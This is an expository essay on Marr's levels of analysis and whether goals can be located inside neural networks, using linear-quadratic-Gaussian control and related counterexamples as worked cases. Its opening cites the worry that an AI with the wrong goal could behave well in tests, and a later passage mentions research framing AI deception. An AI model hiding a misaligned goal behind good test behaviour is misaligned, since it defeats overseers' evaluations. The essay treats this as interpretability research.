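# Marr's levels of analysis and the search for goals inside neural networks

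## Marr's three levels and three kinds of claim about a goal

Marr's levels of analysis are three ways of describing a system that processes information: by the problem it solves and why that is the right problem, by the representations and steps it uses, and by the physical parts that carry out those steps. They come from research on vision in the 1970s, and researchers now also apply them to artificial neural networks. Some of those researchers want to know what goals a network has. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a system with the wrong goal could still behave well in tests whenever good behaviour happened to further that goal. This is a reason to look for the goal among the network's internal parts. Marr's levels are relevant to what such a search can find because a description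 that is correct at one level may have no matching part at another.

### The cash register

The levels are named after the neuroscientist David Marr. He explained them using the example of a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (Marr, 1982).

At the computational level, an analyst asks what a machine does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits the rules of shopping. Buying nothing costs nothing, and the order in which goods reach the cashier doesn't change the bill. Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately doesn't change the total, and buying an item and then returning it costs nothing overall. According to Marr, these rules single out addition as the right operation, and they don't depend on how the machine works inside.

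The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, XXXVII in Roman numerals and 100101 in binary. Each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. For example, it is easy to recognize a power of ten in Arabic numerals and a power of two in binary. Cash registers usually use Arabic numerals and the method taught in school, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying.

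The implementational level covers the physical parts. A child using a pencil and a cash register using transistors may add numbers by the same carrying procedure. Marr also gave the unusual example of a computer that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to play tic-tac-toe by the standard unbeatable method.

Many algorithms can therefore carry out the same computation, and the same algorithm can run on many kinds of hardware. Marr called the levels "coupled, but only loosely": the hardware favours some algorithms and the problem rules out others, but a wide choice remains. For example, he and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes to judge depth, and he later proposed another. Both relied on the same computational theory, so the theory could not show which one, if either, the brain uses. Experiments on human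 perception counted against the earlier algorithm and in favour of the later one.

Even so, Marr thought the computational level was the most important and the most neglected. In his view, neurons alone can no more explain perception than feathers alone can explain how birds fly, because a feather's structure makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

The scheme originally had four levels. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) included a level of mechanisms between the algorithm and the hardware. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) gave adders, multipliers and memories as examples of such mechanisms, and illustrated the whole scheme with the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The mathematical theory of the transform is the same whether a digital computer performs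 it with a serial procedure, the fast Fourier transform, or a laser and photographic plates perform it optically.

### Terms for describing an agent

A neural network might steer a simulated animal through a maze with cheese in one square and water in another. At each step the animal can move up, down, left or right. The network's policy maps what it has observed to what it does. When the whole maze is in view, we can write the policy as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s.

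The network consists of units joined by weights, numbers that determine how strongly one unit's output affects another. Training sets the weights, which in most networks then stay fixed. An activation is the number a unit produces for a particular input, so activations change from one step of the maze to the next.

Researchers study these numbers mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen variable, such as the position of the cheese, from the activations. In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation or a weight and observes what the system does. In activation patching, for instance, the researcher replaces the activations at one place in the network to see whether the output changes. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) stress in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that both tools are necessary because finding information in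 the activations does not establish that the network uses it.

A world model is information that can be used to predict the state of the environment and the effects of actions. For the maze agent, a map of the walls would be part of a world model. A goal is what the agent's choices are directed towards, and researchers write it as a target square, a cost to keep low, or a reward or utility to make large. The particular numbers matter little. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) recall von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result that if a utility function u captures an agent's preferences, then so does au + b, for any positive a and any b.

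Researchers disagree about how much an agent must have inside it before the word "goal" applies. For Abel and Ho, a goal is a representation that combines flexibly with knowledge of the world to guide behaviour. Psychologists test for this by changing what an action leads to, for example by moving the water in a maze. If a rat then stops running to the old place after very little training, they take this as evidence of a goal rather than a habit. MacDermott and colleagues give a less demanding definition, which doesn't require a representation. They count a decision as goal-directed to the extent that one can predict it well by supposing that it maximises some utility. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine and criticise this definition in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

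Marr used "goal" in a different sense. In his summary of the computational level, the "goal of the computation" means the analyst's account of the problem. The goal of the cash register's computation is to add, but this does not imply that the register wants to add.

Engineers also use "goal" to mean the training objective, the quantity that training pushes a network to raise or lower. Ku and colleagues start their computational-level analysis of language models from this objective, which for most of training is to predict the next word or piece of a word. McCoy and colleagues used it to predict that language models would do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where frequency should not matter. Results from GPT-4, a 2023 model, fit this prediction. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17%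 of the time when the answer was 29, a less common number. The training objective can explain this difference without assuming that GPT-4 prefers the number 30.

Marr described a case in which the problem and the machinery look very different. A housefly steers to intercept another fly a few inches away. Its visual system supplies the angle of a small moving patch and the speed at which that angle changes, and a fixed formula converts these into a turning force. An elephant a hundred yards away can trigger the same chase, which then fails because the formula's constants suit a nearby fly. Marr thought it extremely unlikely that the fly has any explicit representation of the visual world around it. "Intercept the other fly" fairly describes the problem, but nothing in this steering system needs to represent another fly as something to catch.

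### Three sentences about one agent

A behavioural claim is about what a system does or would do, such as "The maze agent acts as if it wanted the cheese and not the water." A functional claim is about an internal variable and how the system uses it, regardless of where that variable is located. An example is "Something inside the agent marks cheese as the thing to reach, and the agent's choice of moves depends on that mark." A mechanistic claim is about which parts of the network do this and how, such as "These forty units in the third layer mark cheese as the thing to reach, and the weights leading out of them bias the choice of move."

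One of these claims can be true when another is false. A lookup table with the correct move for every possible maze would make the behavioural claim true, though it contains no mark. A network might also carry such a mark in a pattern spread over so many units that nobody could point to the forty units, or any other short list, that held it. The functional claim would still be true.

Behavioural claims are closest to Marr's computational level, functional claims to the algorithmic level and mechanistic claims to the implementational level. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) sorts statements about language models in much the same way. Its example of a computational claim is that a model can complete sentences grammatically. Its example of an algorithmic claim is that the model first finds the subject, then works out whether it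 is singular or plural, and then picks the verb to match. Its example of an implementational claim is that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number.

The same evidence can bear on more than one level. An observer can learn a good deal about an algorithm from behaviour because, as Marr noted, different algorithms fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Ku and colleagues report that models that take both images and text easily find an object that stands out by a single feature. When only a combination of features identifies the target, the models do worse as the number of distractors grows. This pattern, which people also show, suggests that the models process many items at once and that features shared between the items interfere. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) similarly argues that carefully structured prompts can help researchers learn about algorithms.

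Evidence from inside a network can also be too weak for the claim it seems to support. A probe that recovers the position of the cheese may have found part of the agent's map, but we would need further evidence to show that the agent treats the cheese's square as its destination.

### The computational level is more than behaviour

Behavioural claims match the computational level only approximately. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) point out in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that most commentators attend to what a system computes and forget that Marr also asked why it computes that. The answer lies in the system's environment.

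Their example is a group of brainstem cells that helps to move the eyes. The cells receive signals for the eye's velocity and produce signals for its position, so they compute integration, adding up velocity over time. They compute this function rather than another because the eye's position is related to its velocity in the same way, so the operation in the brain mirrors a relation in the thing it controls. Even a complete record of the cells' inputs and outputs would not show why they integrate.

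Many philosophers take Marr's computational level to state the task, which the lower levels then explain. Frances Egan takes it to supply only a mathematical function, while Piccinini and Craver regard it as a sketch of the mechanism that omits structural details. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, reject all three readings as unfaithful to Marr's pairing of what is computed with why. The history supports them on this point. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalled that an earlier scheme, which he and Werner Reichardt drew up while studying the fly, had behaviour as its top level, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation.

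Recent writers on AI often merge behaviour with Marr's computational level again. He et al. label the top level "computation/behavior", and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, equates its behavioural level with Marr's computational one. This does little harm in a survey of methods, but in an argument about goals it hides the step from behaviour to a computational account. The maze agent takes the shortest route to the cheese, which is a fact about its behaviour. A computational account adds that this route is the right one because walls block certain moves, each step counts against the agent, and reaching the cheese counts as success. The analyst can state the facts about the maze and the standard of success separately, but this is no evidence that the agent has two corresponding parts.

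The same gap appears in an older debate over whether thinking is symbol manipulation. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a symbolic system can be the correct computational account of a problem people solve, even when the mechanism that solves it works much more like a neural network and only approximates the symbolic solution.

### Where the algorithm ends and the implementation begins

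The line between functional and mechanistic claims is harder to draw, because it depends on the division between Marr's algorithmic and implementational levels, the part of his scheme that fits neural networks least well. A conventional computer's program exists as text, separate from the chip that runs it, whereas a network's weights both determine the steps and help carry them out. Ku and colleagues therefore hold that networks blur the two levels, and that explanations of AI systems may have components that cross between them.

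*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) shows the difficulty in practice. It first analyses DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, and places its learning rule at the algorithmic level and its network's architecture at the implementational level. It then separately analyses the kind of network that DQN uses for vision. This time it places the architecture at the algorithmic level and the processors that run the network at the implementational level. Both placements are reasonable, because a thing's level depends on which system the analyst has chosen to explain.

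Ku and colleagues count a network's weights and units as its implementation, although these are numbers that many different chips could store. This is the useful convention for studying goals.

Bechtel and Shagrir still give a reason to keep the levels apart, using examples from biology. Engineers and biologists look for patterns of organisation that produce the same result in very different materials. For example, two components that inhibit each other can act as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and turns off only when the signal has dropped much lower. Modellers established this without specifying what the components were. A simpler example is renumbering the units in a layer of a neural network and moving their weights with them, which changes where the weights sit but leaves every step of the computation the same. So an algorithm is distinct from any particular arrangement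 of weights, even if nobody has written it down.

The field of mechanistic interpretability uses the word "mechanistic" broadly. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand, so its aim is algorithmic. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) splits the work into finding the circuit (the smallest part of the network responsible for a behaviour) and explaining the algorithm it runs.

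Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many studies locate a component with a causal effect on some behaviour and present this as a mechanistic explanation without saying what operation the component performs. They cite work on where a language model seems to store facts. Researchers had located a component that carried factual information, but intervening on it did not reliably edit the facts. They add that neuroscience has rarely found a one-to-one match between neural parts and their functions. A mechanistic claim about a goal therefore has to identify the parts and show that they function as a goal.

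He and colleagues apply the levels to deception by AI systems. At the algorithmic level, they ask how a model represents the true state of the world and the intention to deceive, and how the two representations combine to determine the output. At the implementational level, they ask whether these representations sit in particular parts of the system or are spread throughout it. They do not consider whether a model could deceive without two such representations, so their questions assume that both exist. An analyst who asks where a network keeps its goal and where it keeps its world model makes the same assumption about those.

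The central question about goals inside networks is whether that assumption holds. For many decision problems, the best behaviour can be written as an estimate of the state of the world and a rule for acting on that estimate given a goal. For some control problems, a theorem called the separation principle guarantees that an engineer can design these two parts independently without losing performance. If a trained network behaves like such a solution, must its weights or activations contain two corresponding parts? If not, what would an observer have to find in the network's behaviour, internal variables or particular weights before saying that it has a goal and where that goal is located?

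## How an optimal controller divides into two parts, and when it does not

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem in control theory is the standard example of a problem whose best solution splits into an estimate and a rule for acting. A small version needs only school algebra, which makes it easy to see what each part contains.

Suppose a boat has to stay above a wreck. Currents push it around, its position readings are noisy, and running the engine burns fuel. The best way to steer depends on where the boat probably is and on how much an error in position matters compared with the fuel used.

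### The problem and its solution

Zheng, Tang and Li (2021), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, describe a system that changes continuously in time with two equations:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + w

y = Cx + v

Here x is the state of the system, such as the boat's position, u is the controller's action, and y is the sensor reading. The matrix A describes how the state changes when left alone, B describes the effect of actions, and C describes how the readings depend on the state. Random noise disturbs both the state (w) and the readings (v), with intensities W and V. The controller has to minimise the long-run average of

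xᵀQx + uᵀRu

where Q penalises distance from zero and R penalises effort. The goal consists of Q and R, together with the choice of zero as the target. A world model would have to supply the rest.

The controller has no direct access to x, so its action can depend only on past readings. The best controller is

dξ/dt = Aξ + Bu + L(y − Cξ)

u = −Kξ

The first line is a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate ξ of the state. The terms Aξ + Bu predict how the state will change, and the last term corrects the prediction in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected readings. The second line turns the estimate into an action. Engineers call L the estimator gain, or Kalman gain, and K the feedback gain.

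Each gain comes from its own Riccati equation, a quadratic equation for an unknown matrix:

AP + PAᵀ − PCᵀV⁻¹CP + W = 0, with L = PCᵀV⁻¹

AᵀS + SA − SBR⁻¹BᵀS + Q = 0, with K = R⁻¹BᵀS

P is the variance of the error in the estimate. S measures the cost of being away from the target. For a controller with perfect readings, starting at x instead of at zero adds xᵀSx to the expected future cost. The equation for P contains neither Q nor R, so an engineer can design the estimator without knowing the goal. The equation for S contains nothing about the sensors or the noise, though both equations contain A.

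### The boat in numbers

Let x be the boat's distance from the wreck along a line, and let the engine set its velocity. Only the engine and random pushes move the boat, so a = 0. One unit of action produces one unit of velocity, and the sensor reads the position directly, so b = c = 1. The cost weights are Q = 4 and R = 1, and the noise intensities are W = V = 1.

The estimator's equation reduces to −P² + 1 = 0, so P = 1 and L = 1. The equation for the control rule reduces to −S² + 4 = 0, so S = 2 and K = 2. The controller sets a velocity of minus twice the estimated distance.

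To see why the two designs don't interfere, let e = x − ξ be the error in the estimate. Subtracting the filter's equation from the boat's gives

de/dt = −e + w − v

The action u has cancelled out because the engine moves the boat and the estimate by the same amount. Steering therefore can't make the estimate better or worse, and the average of e² is always 1. Since the error is uncorrelated with the estimate, the average of x² is the average of ξ² plus 1. The average cost is therefore the average of 4ξ² + u², plus a constant 4 that the controller can't affect. The controller has the exact value of ξ, so the best rule for steering it is the one for a boat whose position is fully known. The total average cost is 6, compared with 2 if the readings were perfect.

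Changing one feature of the problem at a time shows which gain depends on what.

| Boat problem | K | L |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 | 1 |
| Position matters more (Q = 9) | 3 | 1 |
| Noisier readings (V = 4) | 2 | 0.5 |
| A current carries a stray boat further away (a = 1) | 3.24 | 2.41 |

Some proofs that rely on the cancellation of u have been wrong, though the step looks routine. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, point out that actions and readings affect each other. If the control rule is nonlinear, the signals in this loop are no longer Gaussian, which early treatments overlooked. Georgiou and Lindquist give a rigorous proof that also covers a much wider class of noise.

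### The feedback gain is not the goal

It is tempting to call L the world-model part of the controller and K the goal part. The last row of the table counts against this, since K changed although the goal did not. When b = R = 1, the equation for S gives

K = a + √(a² + Q)

A gain of 3 can therefore come from Q = 3 with a = 1, or from Q = 9 with a = 0. In the first case, a current carries the boat away from the wreck, so it needs strong corrections even though position errors matter fairly little. In the second case, there is no current, and position errors matter three times as much. Someone who found this gain inside a controller could not infer the controller's goal without also knowing a.

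K also depends on Q and R only through their ratio. Doubling both leaves K unchanged, just as rescaling a utility function leaves an agent's preferences unchanged. K specifies how to pursue a goal in one environment, and if the environment changes, the same goal requires a different K.

### Separation and certainty equivalence

Because the separation principle holds for LQG problems, an engineer can design L and K independently. Certainty equivalence is the property that the best control rule treats the estimate as if it were the true state. *Optimal Neural Codes for Control and Estimation* (Susemihl, Opper and Meir) describes it as a special case of separation. Certainty equivalence holds for the boat controller, because K would still be 2 if the readings were perfect.

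Without certainty equivalence, a controller may still consist of an estimator followed by a rule, but the rule may need more than a single best guess of the state. *Combining learning and control in linear systems* (Malikopoulos, 2024) calls a strategy "separated" if it uses past observations and actions only through the information state, which is the probability distribution of the system's state given all the data so far. Suppose a maze agent's evidence puts the cheese in either the left or the right corner with equal probability. An agent that acted on the average position would head for the middle, where there is no cheese, whereas one that used the whole distribution could go to one corner and look.

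This broader kind of separation applies to many nonlinear problems. According to *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025), whether it applies depends mainly on what data the controller has at each decision (the information pattern). Even when it does apply, an engineer may still have to consider the sensors when choosing the control rule.

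Both properties identify the best mapping from readings to actions and give one way to compute it, but a device could compute the same mapping differently. For the boat, the mapping is to weight each past reading by e⁻³ᵗ, where t is its age, add up the results and multiply by −2. This recipe doesn't refer to an estimate or a cost. As Zheng and colleagues note, the optimal LQG controller is unique only in its input-output behaviour, and many sets of internal states and matrices produce that behaviour. In Marr's terms, the separation principle is part of a computational account, so it does not establish that K and L appear anywhere in the weights of a network that steers the boat perfectly.

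For other problems the division breaks down earlier, in the ideal solution itself.

### Risk-sensitive control: the estimator depends on the cost

An LQG controller minimises average cost, so one very bad outcome counts no more than several mildly bad outcomes that add up to the same amount. A risk-sensitive controller gives extra weight to very bad outcomes. One standard version minimises the rate at which the average of exp(θ/2 × total cost) grows over time. The number θ sets the degree of caution, and θ = 0 gives the ordinary LQG problem.

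In the boat problem, the estimator's equation then becomes

−(1 − θQ)P² + 1 = 0

The cost weight Q now appears in the estimator's equation, so an engineer can no longer design the estimator without knowing the goal. With θ = 3/16 and Q = 4, the equation's solution is P = 2, and the estimator gain L doubles from 1 to 2. With the same θ and Q = 1, L is only about 1.11.

The estimate also changes, because the filter gains an extra term, θPQξ, which equals 1.5ξ when Q = 4. This term makes the filter predict that the boat will drift away from the wreck, although the boat has no such tendency. The resulting ξ is pessimistic by design, and less accurate on average than the ordinary estimate. The rule for acting now also depends on how noisy the sensor is.

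In one sense, this controller still divides into an estimator and a control rule, but neither part is purely about the world or purely about the goal. A probe that recovered ξ from it would recover a quantity that depends on both.

### Dual control: actions that also gather information

Steering the boat did not affect the quality of its position readings. In many other problems, such as when a robot moves its own camera, each action both changes the system and affects how much the controller can learn about it. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum called this dual control around 1960.

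Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, show that a small departure from LQG is enough to make the separation principle sub-optimal. They keep the linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, but let the action change the strength of the signal that reaches the sensor.

A two-step case illustrates their equations. The initial estimate of the state is 5, with a variance of 5. Each action adds directly to the state, and all the cost weights are 1. The first reading is (3 + u) times the state, plus noise with a variance of 0.2. The ordinary LQG rule sets the first action to u = −3. This makes the multiplier zero, so the reading contains only noise, and the remaining uncertainty adds 2.5 to the expected cost.

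An action of −2.6 or −3.4 moves the state slightly less well, which adds 0.4 to the cost. But it also lets the sensor pick up a signal, which cuts the variance from 5 to 1 and the cost of uncertainty from 2.5 to 0.5. The two costs total 0.9, compared with 2.5 under the LQG rule.

Sattar and colleagues prove that this can happen more generally in two-step problems with one variable. If the LQG action exactly cancels the signal and the sensor noise is low enough, that action is a local maximum of the cost, and two different actions are equally good. They also describe a controller whose sensor works only when the controller acts. If the initial estimate is zero, the LQG action is also zero. The controller then receives no information, so its estimate stays at zero and it never acts.

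A Kalman filter still gives the best estimate in these problems, and the controller needs to remember only that estimate and its variance. But a good rule for acting has to take account of how the sensor works, so the estimator and controller can't be designed independently. This also makes it harder to infer a goal from actions. The LQG rule multiplies the estimate of 5 by −0.6, whereas an action of −2.6 corresponds to a multiplier of −0.52. An observer who assumed that action was meant only to reach the target would conclude that position mattered less than it did.

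### Witsenhausen's counterexample: a missing memory

In the 1960s some researchers conjectured that nonlinear control rules could never beat linear ones when the system was linear, the cost quadratic and the noise Gaussian. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, pointed out that the existing proofs covered only a single controller with perfect memory. He showed that the conjecture is false without this condition.

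His example has two controllers, which act one after the other. The initial state x₀ is Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The first controller observes x₀ exactly and adds u₁ to it, giving x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The second controller receives only y, which is x₁ plus noise with a variance of 1, and subtracts u₂, leaving x₂ = x₁ − u₂. They share the cost

k²u₁² + x₂²

The first controller has perfect information, but its action is penalized. The second can act without penalty, but it has only a noisy measurement and no record of x₀ or u₁.

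In the much-studied case k = 0.2 and σ = 5, the best pair of linear rules has an expected cost of 0.96. Witsenhausen considered a different strategy, in which the first controller moves every positive x₀ to +5 and every negative x₀ to −5. The second controller then only has to determine which of two points, ten units apart, produced its reading, and the noise is almost never large enough to cause a mistake. The expected cost falls to about 0.40, nearly all of it from the first controller's action, which both moves the state and sends a signal to the second controller.

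The second controller should still estimate x₁ and subtract the estimate, but the best estimate depends on how the first controller behaves. Suppose the reading is y = 2. If the first controller moves everything to +5 or −5, the best estimate of x₁ is almost exactly 5. If it instead uses one of the two best linear rules for this case, which shrinks x₀ by about 4%, the best estimate is about 1.9.

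This can't happen in the ordinary LQG problem. Malikopoulos proves that when a controller keeps all its data, including its own past actions, the information state doesn't depend on the strategy that chose those actions. In Witsenhausen's problem, the second controller has no record of the first action, so it must use the first controller's strategy to interpret its reading. A good strategy depends on k, which sets how heavily effort is penalized, so a designer can't finish the estimator before considering the cost function.

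Witsenhausen notes that the same situation arises with one controller instead of two if its memory is limited. A network that carries only a few numbers from one step to the next can be in this situation, because its later steps may have no record of what its earlier steps observed or did.

*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) derives the previously unknown exact conditions under which linear rules are best for this problem. If σ is at most 1/2, linear rules are best for every positive k. For larger σ they are best only when k is at or above a threshold, which rises towards 2 as σ increases. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, so k = 0.2 is far below it.

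Below the threshold, the first controller's best rule is very irregular. The ratio of x₁ to x₀ keeps fluctuating however large x₀ becomes. Lu and Li prove that no function in a broad class of well-behaved functions matches this rule exactly. The class includes every function that a finite network of rectified linear units, a common type of artificial neuron, can compute. The proof does not rule out that such a network could approximate the rule closely.

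### The best sensor for control

The separation principle and certainty equivalence both assume a fixed sensor. If the designer can also choose the sensor, the best choice depends on the goal.

Suppose the boat can now drift in two independent directions. Position matters more from north to south (Q = 4, so K = 2) than from east to west (Q = 1, so K = 1), and everything else is as before. The designer can make one sensor more precise only by making the other less precise, because the product of their noise intensities must equal 1. Two equally good sensors give an error variance of 1 in each direction, for the lowest possible total of 2. But each unit of variance in a given direction adds that direction's K² to the cost, so imperfect readings add 4 + 1 = 5 to it.

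Now let the noise intensity be 1/4 for the north–south sensor and 4 for the east–west one. The error variances become 1/2 and 2, so their total rises to 2.5 and the estimate is worse overall. These sensors are still better for control, because the cost due to imperfect readings falls to 2 + 2 = 4.

Susemihl and colleagues found the same effect in a model of sensory neurons, in problems where certainty equivalence holds. When one coordinate mattered more than another, the best neural code for estimation gave them equal weight, while the best code for control gave more weight to the important one. For a pair of oscillators, the best code for control used almost all its resources on one coordinate. Narrowly tuned neurons give fewer but more precise spikes, and the best tuning width for control also differed from the best width for estimation.

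Training a neural network usually adjusts the layers that process the input along with those that choose the action, so information about the goal can end up in the part of the network that looks like perception.

### A separation principle for nonlinear systems

Most real systems are nonlinear, and no general separation principle covers them. Engineers often design the estimator and the control rule separately anyway, because it is convenient. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives four conditions under which designing them separately is guaranteed to produce a stable system. Its central idea is contraction, which means that any two possible trajectories of a system approach each other exponentially fast.

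- If the control rule had access to the true state, it would make the controlled system contracting, with a single resting point.
- Small changes in the estimate cause at most proportionately small changes in the action, and small changes in the action have at most proportionately small effects on the system's motion.
- When the estimate is exactly right, the estimator predicts the same motion that the system actually follows.
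- The estimator is itself contracting, whatever actions and readings it receives.

Under these conditions, the estimate converges to the true state and the system converges to its resting point, both exponentially fast and from any starting point, even if the system would be unstable without control. In the linear case, the requirements reduce to the familiar ones, and A − BK and A − LC determine the two rates of contraction. For the boat with K = 2 and L = 1, the rates are 2 for the control rule and 1 for the estimator. With no noise, the error in the estimate would shrink like e⁻ᵗ, and this slower rate would limit how fast the boat settled above the wreck.

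The theorem guarantees stability but not the lowest cost, and its conditions don't involve a cost. Its closest equivalent to a goal is the resting point, which depends on both the control rule and the controlled system, so the same rule could bring a different system to rest somewhere else.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If there were no noise, setting the boat's velocity to minus the latest reading would also bring it back to the wreck, without any estimate.

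## How one solution can be built in networks without those parts

The boat controller is small enough to rewrite by hand as a neural network. Substituting its control rule into its filter, which contains the action u, gives

dξ/dt = (a − bK − Lc)ξ + Ly

u = −Kξ

This is a recurrent network with three weights and a single unit, whose activation is ξ. The input weight L multiplies the sensor reading, the recurrent weight a − bK − Lc multiplies the unit's own activation, and the output weight −K multiplies the activation to give the action. With a = 0, b = c = 1, K = 2 and L = 1, the input weight is 1, the recurrent weight is −3 and the output weight is −2. If the network is run in time steps of 0.1, each new activation is 0.7 times the old one plus 0.1 times the new reading.

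### One weight, two sources

The recurrent weight of −3 is the sum of −2, which depends on the goal, and −1, which depends on the noise. The goal affects the weight because the filter has to predict where the engine will take the boat, and the engine's action depends on K. Once training or an engineer has stored the sum as one number, the network contains no record of how much came from each source.

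| Boat problem | Recurrent | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Position matters more (Q = 9) | −4 | 1 | −3 |
| Noisier readings (V = 4) | −2.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| A current carries a stray boat further away (a = 1) | −4.65 | 2.41 | −3.24 |

Raising Q from 4 to 9 changes two of the three weights, but neither depends only on the goal. The recurrent weight also depends on sensor noise. The output weight, like K, also depends on the current, but not on sensor noise.

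Two networks with identical behaviour can also differ in how many weights depend on the goal, because of how they are wired. If the network had a fourth connection that fed the action back into the unit, the unit's equation would be dξ/dt = −ξ + u + y, with u = −2ξ as before. The boat would move in exactly the same way, but raising Q to 9 would now change only the output weight.

### Rescaling a unit

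If we double the input weight and halve the output weight, the activation is always twice the estimate and the action stays the same. The weights become (−3, 2, −1), which the Riccati equations also give for a different problem, in which position matters a quarter as much (Q = 1, so K = 1) and the sensor noise has a quarter of the intensity (V = 1/4, so L = 2). An analyst who read K off the output weight would therefore underestimate how much position matters by a factor of four.

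Rescaling the unit changes neither the recurrent weight nor the product of the input and output weights. For a boat with a = 0 and b = c = 1, these equal −(K + L) and −KL. An analyst who knew a, b and c could therefore work out from these two quantities that the gains K and L were 1 and 2, but not which was which.

### Mixing two units

A network with more units can implement the same solution in many more ways. Suppose the engine sets the boat's acceleration instead of its velocity, so the controller has to estimate both position and velocity. The cost weights are 4 for position, 0 for velocity and 1 for effort. Random pushes have intensity 2 on position and 1 on velocity, and the sensor measures position with noise of intensity 1. The Riccati equations give K = (2, 2) and L = (2, 1).

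In the most readable network, one unit holds the position estimate and the other the velocity estimate. But one unit could equally well hold the sum of the two estimates and the other their difference. The table gives the weights for both networks, with the recurrent weights into the first unit before the slash and those into the second unit after it. The last two rows show the same networks after the goal changes so that velocity also counts, with a cost weight of 5.

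| Network | Recurrent | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity | −2, 1 / −3, −2 | 2, 1 | −2, −2 |
| Sum and difference | −3, −2 / 2, −1 | 3, 1 | −2, 0 |
| Position and velocity, new goal | −2, 1 / −3, −3 | 2, 1 | −2, −3 |
| Sum and difference, new goal | −3.5, −1.5 / 2.5, −1.5 | 3, 1 | −2.5, 0.5 |

The networks in the first two rows steer identically. In the second network, one unit has an output weight of zero. An analyst who assumed that unit was the velocity estimate would wrongly conclude that the controller ignored velocity. Changing the goal alters two of the eight weights in the readable network and six of the eight in the mixed one.

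Control theorists call this kind of rewriting a similarity transformation. It replaces the activations ξ with Tξ, where T is any invertible matrix. The recurrent, input and output weights F, G and H become TFT⁻¹, TG and HT⁻¹. Each T that mixes the activations is cancelled by a T⁻¹ before the action, so the network's behaviour does not change. In the example, the rows of T are (1, 1) and (1, −1).

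A similarity transformation preserves the position estimate. In the mixed network, the estimate is half the sum of the two activations, so a linear probe could easily find it. A probe couldn't find the goal this way, because the cost weights affected the network's design but no combination of activations in either network represents them.

### Which version training finds

An engineer who solves the Riccati equations gets a controller with a separate estimator and gain, but a training process may not produce one. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Controller Reduction in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control with Performance Bounds* that an estimator followed by a gain is a special case of the general controller, which can have any recurrent, input and output matrices. The general form suits training without a model of the system because it doesn't refer to A, B or C.

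Gradient descent adjusts all these weights in small steps that lower the cost, and it can settle only at a stationary point, where the slope of the cost is zero in every direction. Zheng and colleagues studied the stationary points of the LQG cost for controllers with as many internal states as the system has. A controller is minimal if it has no redundant internal state, meaning the readings can influence every part of its state and every part can influence the action. They proved that every stationary point that is a minimal controller is globally optimal and is a similarity transformation of the Riccati solution.

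For a system with n state variables, T has n² entries, so these optimal controllers form a family of dimension n². For the original boat, the family is a one-dimensional curve. For the boat with position and velocity, it has four dimensions in a space of eight weights, and for a system with ten state variables, it has a hundred dimensions. The readable controller is one point in this family. Every point has the same cost, so the cost does not favor the readable controller during training.

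In the three-weight network, the starting weights determine which version training reaches. The training loss depends on the input and output weights only through their product, so gradient descent with very small steps keeps the difference between their squares constant. In the readable network this difference is 1² − 2² = −3, so training can reach it only from starting weights with the same difference. If the input and output weights start at 0.1 and −0.1, and training converges, the network ends at (−3, 1.41, −1.41). Neither K nor L appears among these weights. A small penalty on large weights, which engineers often add to training, also favours this version.

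Zheng and colleagues also ran gradient descent on a well-known two-state problem for which the Riccati solution has K = (5, 5) and L = (5, 5). When they trained all the weights, descent had not converged after 10,000 steps. They then fixed some weights at 0 or 1, in a standard arrangement that leaves four weights free and can still produce the optimal behaviour. With those weights fixed, descent from different starting points converged to the same optimal controller. Its recurrent weights were (0, 1) in the first row and (−26, −8) in the second, its input weights were 0 and 1, and its output weights were 25 and −50. None of these weights is 5, but a similarity transformation turns this controller into the Riccati solution. Descent found this version because of which weights the researchers had fixed.

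The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will converge, and a stationary point with redundant internal states may be far from optimal. For example, if the system is stable without control, a network whose input and output weights are all zero is at a stationary point even though it does nothing. In two further experiments, descent from random starting weights stalled for thousands of steps, while descent that started near the optimum finished within a few hundred.

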